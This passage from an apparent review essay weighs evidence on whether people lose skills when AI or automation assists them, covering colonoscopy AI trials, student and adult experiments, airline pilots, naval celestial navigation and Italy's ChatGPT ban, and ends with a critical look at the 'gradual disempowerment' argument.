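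The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without AI. The margin of error around this 6-point drop is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but for more than a third of the patients they did not know the reason for the examination. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had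 found without it a few months earlier. Less careful searching could have lowered detection both with and without AI, but so could a change in the patients. The detection rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could happen by chance if those centres had just had an unusually good few months.

The Polish study ended while the centres were still using AI, so it could not show whether the doctors' unaided results would recover. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before AI, with AI and after its removal. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each of the three phases. The team counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma,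 so only the changes between phases can be compared with the Polish figures.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether.

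That would make it a short lag, but the trial cannot confirm it. The Norwegian doctors used AI throughout the second phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided skill fell and then recovered or never fell. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. The trial could also have missed a loss. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced group had an average of 17 months between the first and third phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

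Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although learning over time complicates that result too. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls the result a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

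### Students and volunteers who lose their AI

In the best-known classroom experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that, among roughly 1,000 students, those with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the others during practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam, which they took without it. Bastani's team also tested a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that it largely avoided the harm.

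The students were practising material they were still learning, and those who copied answers probably learned less of it, so the lower exam scores do not show that they forgot anything. Such students need to learn what they missed, whereas the dependence models in the previous section mostly describe people who lose a skill they once had. The experiment did not follow the students to see how quickly they caught up.

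*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested adults on a skill most of them already had. In the first of three randomised experiments, people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant and then did three more without help. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three, against 74 per cent in the other group. But the team excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers, so the gap probably looked larger than it was.

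The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions first. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent among 585 people. It also depended on how people had used the assistant:

| Use of the AI assistant | Share of the AI group | Problems solved after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
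| No assistant offered | – | 77% |

People in the AI group chose how to use the assistant, so the differences among them may partly reflect who they were rather than how they used it. They had scored about equally well on the first, easy problems, but some may still have been more determined than others. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76 per cent of the final questions correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the other group.

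Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make an adult forget fractions. Part of the gap is probably because the other group had just practised on the same kind of problem. Motivation may explain some of the rest, because in two of the three experiments people who had lost their assistant skipped significantly more questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder and people turn to AI again. This feedback is plausible and of the kind assumed in the models, but the team did not test whether it continues from day to day. They tested everyone immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

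A smaller experiment measured people before, during and after access to AI. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 adults to put six objects in the right order from a set of clues. In the middle phase, some could have a simulated AI reveal an object's position in exchange for a small penalty, which was higher for one group than for another. All three groups were faster by the end. People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the higher-penalty group by 1.66, and the lower-penalty group by 1.32. The difference between the group without AI and the lower-penalty group was only weakly significant. All three groups were equally accurate in the final phase, but the lower-penalty group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

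So AI may have slowed learning on this task, but it did not leave people worse at it than when they started. The time people spent thinking for themselves predicted their improvement better than the number of times they asked for help did. Like Liu's team, Wu and colleagues ran the final test in the same session.

Some studies found no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people with less education still did modestly better in a follow-up exercise after losing their AI assistant, and that neither education group did worse. The follow-up came immediately and did not require the same skills as the main task, so it is weak evidence of lasting learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) that found neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain. But it also describes one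 by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

The type of help could account for some of the disagreement. Frigerio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI explanations helped people learn when they had to decide for themselves. Recommendations improved the immediate decision but taught people less. This matches the results for Bastani's tutor, though a tool that helps a beginner learn may not help an expert who has come to depend on AI relearn a skill.

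Longer studies are rarer. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed a lasting disadvantage in what they remembered. The trial did not measure whether further study without AI closed the gap.

### Losing a skill and relearning it

Airline pilots are a better test of what happens to skills people once had, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out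 the next navigational step and noticing a failed instrument.

The pilots who did worst on these tasks also tended to let their minds wander more while the automation was flying. Casner and colleagues concluded that staying mentally engaged may help preserve these skills. But the researchers did not test the pilots before they had used automation, so the study cannot show how much skill each pilot had lost. They also did not retrain the pilots to see how fast the skills came back.

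Research on other skills also finds that they fade without practice. Krakauer describes an analysis of 53 studies in which people lost almost no skill immediately after training but a great deal after a year without practice. In Krakauer's fit, skills that depend on thinking and accuracy faded about twice as fast as physical ones. Krakauer also cites evidence that airline pilots' manual flying depends far more on how recently they have flown by hand than on their total experience.

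In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning matters more for recovery than the speed of loss, but far fewer of these studies measure it. Hermann Ebbinghaus (1885) memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and then relearned them faster than he had first learned them. Later psychologists distinguished how well a memory is stored from how easily a person can retrieve it. If disuse mainly affects retrieval, a former expert who seems to have lost a skill may recover it much faster than a beginner could learn it.

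The equation by Park and colleagues leaves out this advantage because it treats someone who has lost a skill like someone who never had it. The recovery times it predicts may be too long for experienced workers, but could still be about right for the next generation, who would have nothing to relearn. However, relearning a list of syllables is very different from relearning a profession, in which the tools, rules and colleagues may also have changed.

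### Pilots flying by hand again

Aviation regulators have tried to reverse dependence on automation without taking the automation away. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew raised the nose until the wings stopped producing enough lift, and did not recover before the aircraft hit the sea. All 228 people on board died. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The agency had found an increase in manual handling errors in its analysis of flight data, and warned that constant use of the autopilot does not reinforce the skills pilots need when it fails.

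The alert was advice, so airlines still had to decide when hand-flying was safe. A pilot can practise on a quiet approach in good weather, but in crowded airspace the extra work may distract both pilots from other dangers. Practising in easy conditions also does little to prepare pilots for a sudden failure at night. Later that year, a binding US rule required airlines to train pilots in hand-flown arrivals and departures, unreliable airspeed readings and recovery from full stalls, with a deadline in 2019. Many simulators could not reproduce a full stall realistically, so operators had to upgrade them before they could teach recovery properly.

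It is hard to tell whether the advice worked. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that information, regulators could not tell whether more practice improved skills or reduced accidents. Accidents are also too rare, and have too many causes, to be a useful measure over a few years.

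Krakauer cites research describing a vicious circle in which pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence and so leave the automation on. The pilots who most need to practise may therefore be the least likely to volunteer. Compulsory training can break this circle, but only for as long as the training continues.

### Navigating by the stars

The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn celestial navigation in the late 1990s. Navigators using this method measure the angle of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant, then use tables to work out their position. Satellite navigation was far quicker and more accurate. The academy brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or falsify satellite signals, or attack the satellites or the computers that use them.

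The Navy needed teachers, course materials and time in a crowded curriculum to bring back celestial navigation, but it did not have to rediscover the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since merchant officers needed it for their licences. Some naval officers who had learned it were also still serving, because the gap in teaching had lasted less than twenty years. A fifty-year gap would have left far fewer of them, although the written method would have survived.

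The Navy also restored only part of the old way of working. Its ships kept satellite navigation and used the stars as a backup. Naval Observatory software could already calculate a position from sextant readings, so navigators did not always have to do the mathematics by hand. This backup was a sensible response to the threat of jamming, but it would be less useful if the ship's computers also failed.

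Public accounts of the Navy's reintroduced navigation course mostly describe the lessons and the reasons for them. They do not give enough information to judge how well new officers can fix a ship's position at sea after several years without practice. Reintroducing the course shows that an organisation can start teaching a skill again. To show that it could operate without satellite navigation, the Navy would have to switch the system off on a working ship for long enough to expose mistakes.

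### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2024) used this sudden loss of access to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises their results for 36,000 users. Experienced programmers were about as productive overall as before, with small slowdowns on simple tasks such as fixing errors. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code without ChatGPT.

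In an earlier analysis, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. They also found that more people in Italy started using tools to get around internet blocks. The quick recovery may therefore mean that programmers went back to their old methods, regained access to ChatGPT, or did some of both.

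The ban is also weak evidence about dependence today. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so most users had built up their skills without it, and other AI coding tools remained available. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes the finding as no significant overall effect over a short period. The effect could be much larger after several years of use, when a team may have hired people who have never worked without AI.

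A company that suspends its own coding assistant could collect better evidence, because it can see who has access and compare the same teams before, during and after. It would need to block other AI tools and count errors and unfinished work as well as lines of code. It should also assess routine work and rare emergencies separately, since a team may manage its normal tasks but be unable to repair a system it cannot understand without the AI. The share of a company's code that AI writes does not show whether its staff could take over, because two firms could have the same share while only one still employs people able to do the work.

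### Losing control while skills survive

These cases all concern whether people can still do the work. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions even if they keep that ability. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These needs give ordinary people influence beyond their formal rights. If nurses or train drivers strike, for example, the work stops and the employer has to negotiate.

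Suppose AI systems can do most jobs more cheaply than people. A company that keeps its human staff has higher costs than its rivals, so it replaces them, and a strike by the remaining workers disrupts little of its work. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to serve them. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work and consent. Those companies can spend some of their income lobbying for rules that suit them, and AI-made news and entertainment can change what voters want. All this can happen without any AI system seeking power or any single decision looking dangerous.

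Retraining would do little to reverse such a change. Even if the accountants in the opening section recovered every skill they had lost, their firm would still prefer the AI as long as it cost less. A firm or country that restored human work while others did not could fall behind. In the terms used for lakes, competition is the pressure, and no single firm or country can reduce it.

People do not need jobs to have power. Pensioners own shares and vote, and politicians in many democracies pay close attention to them. Citizens could in principle live on income from AI companies that they own or tax. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that laws protect these rights only as long as the institutions behind them respond to people, and that pensioners live in states that still need other people's work. That risk is real, but it does not follow that ownership and voting would fail.

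Another objection is that AI systems which reliably served their users could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. That might make it easier for competing firms or countries to reach agreements. But an AI system that serves a company faithfully may also recommend replacing its staff, so reliable systems alone would not remove the pressure to compete.

Oil-rich states offer a partial historical test, because their governments can often raise money without taxing most of their citizens. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for natural resources to make governments more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If the comparison holds, institutions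 built before the money arrives may protect citizens. However, even oil states still need people to run hospitals, offices and armies, and widespread automation could remove that need as well.

Liu and colleagues present their experiments as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. The experiments support one possible part of it, since people who give up sooner without AI may take part less. But a test with three fraction problems cannot show whether a government still depends on its citizens, or whether a company's directors could shut down an AI system that earns most of the company's revenue.
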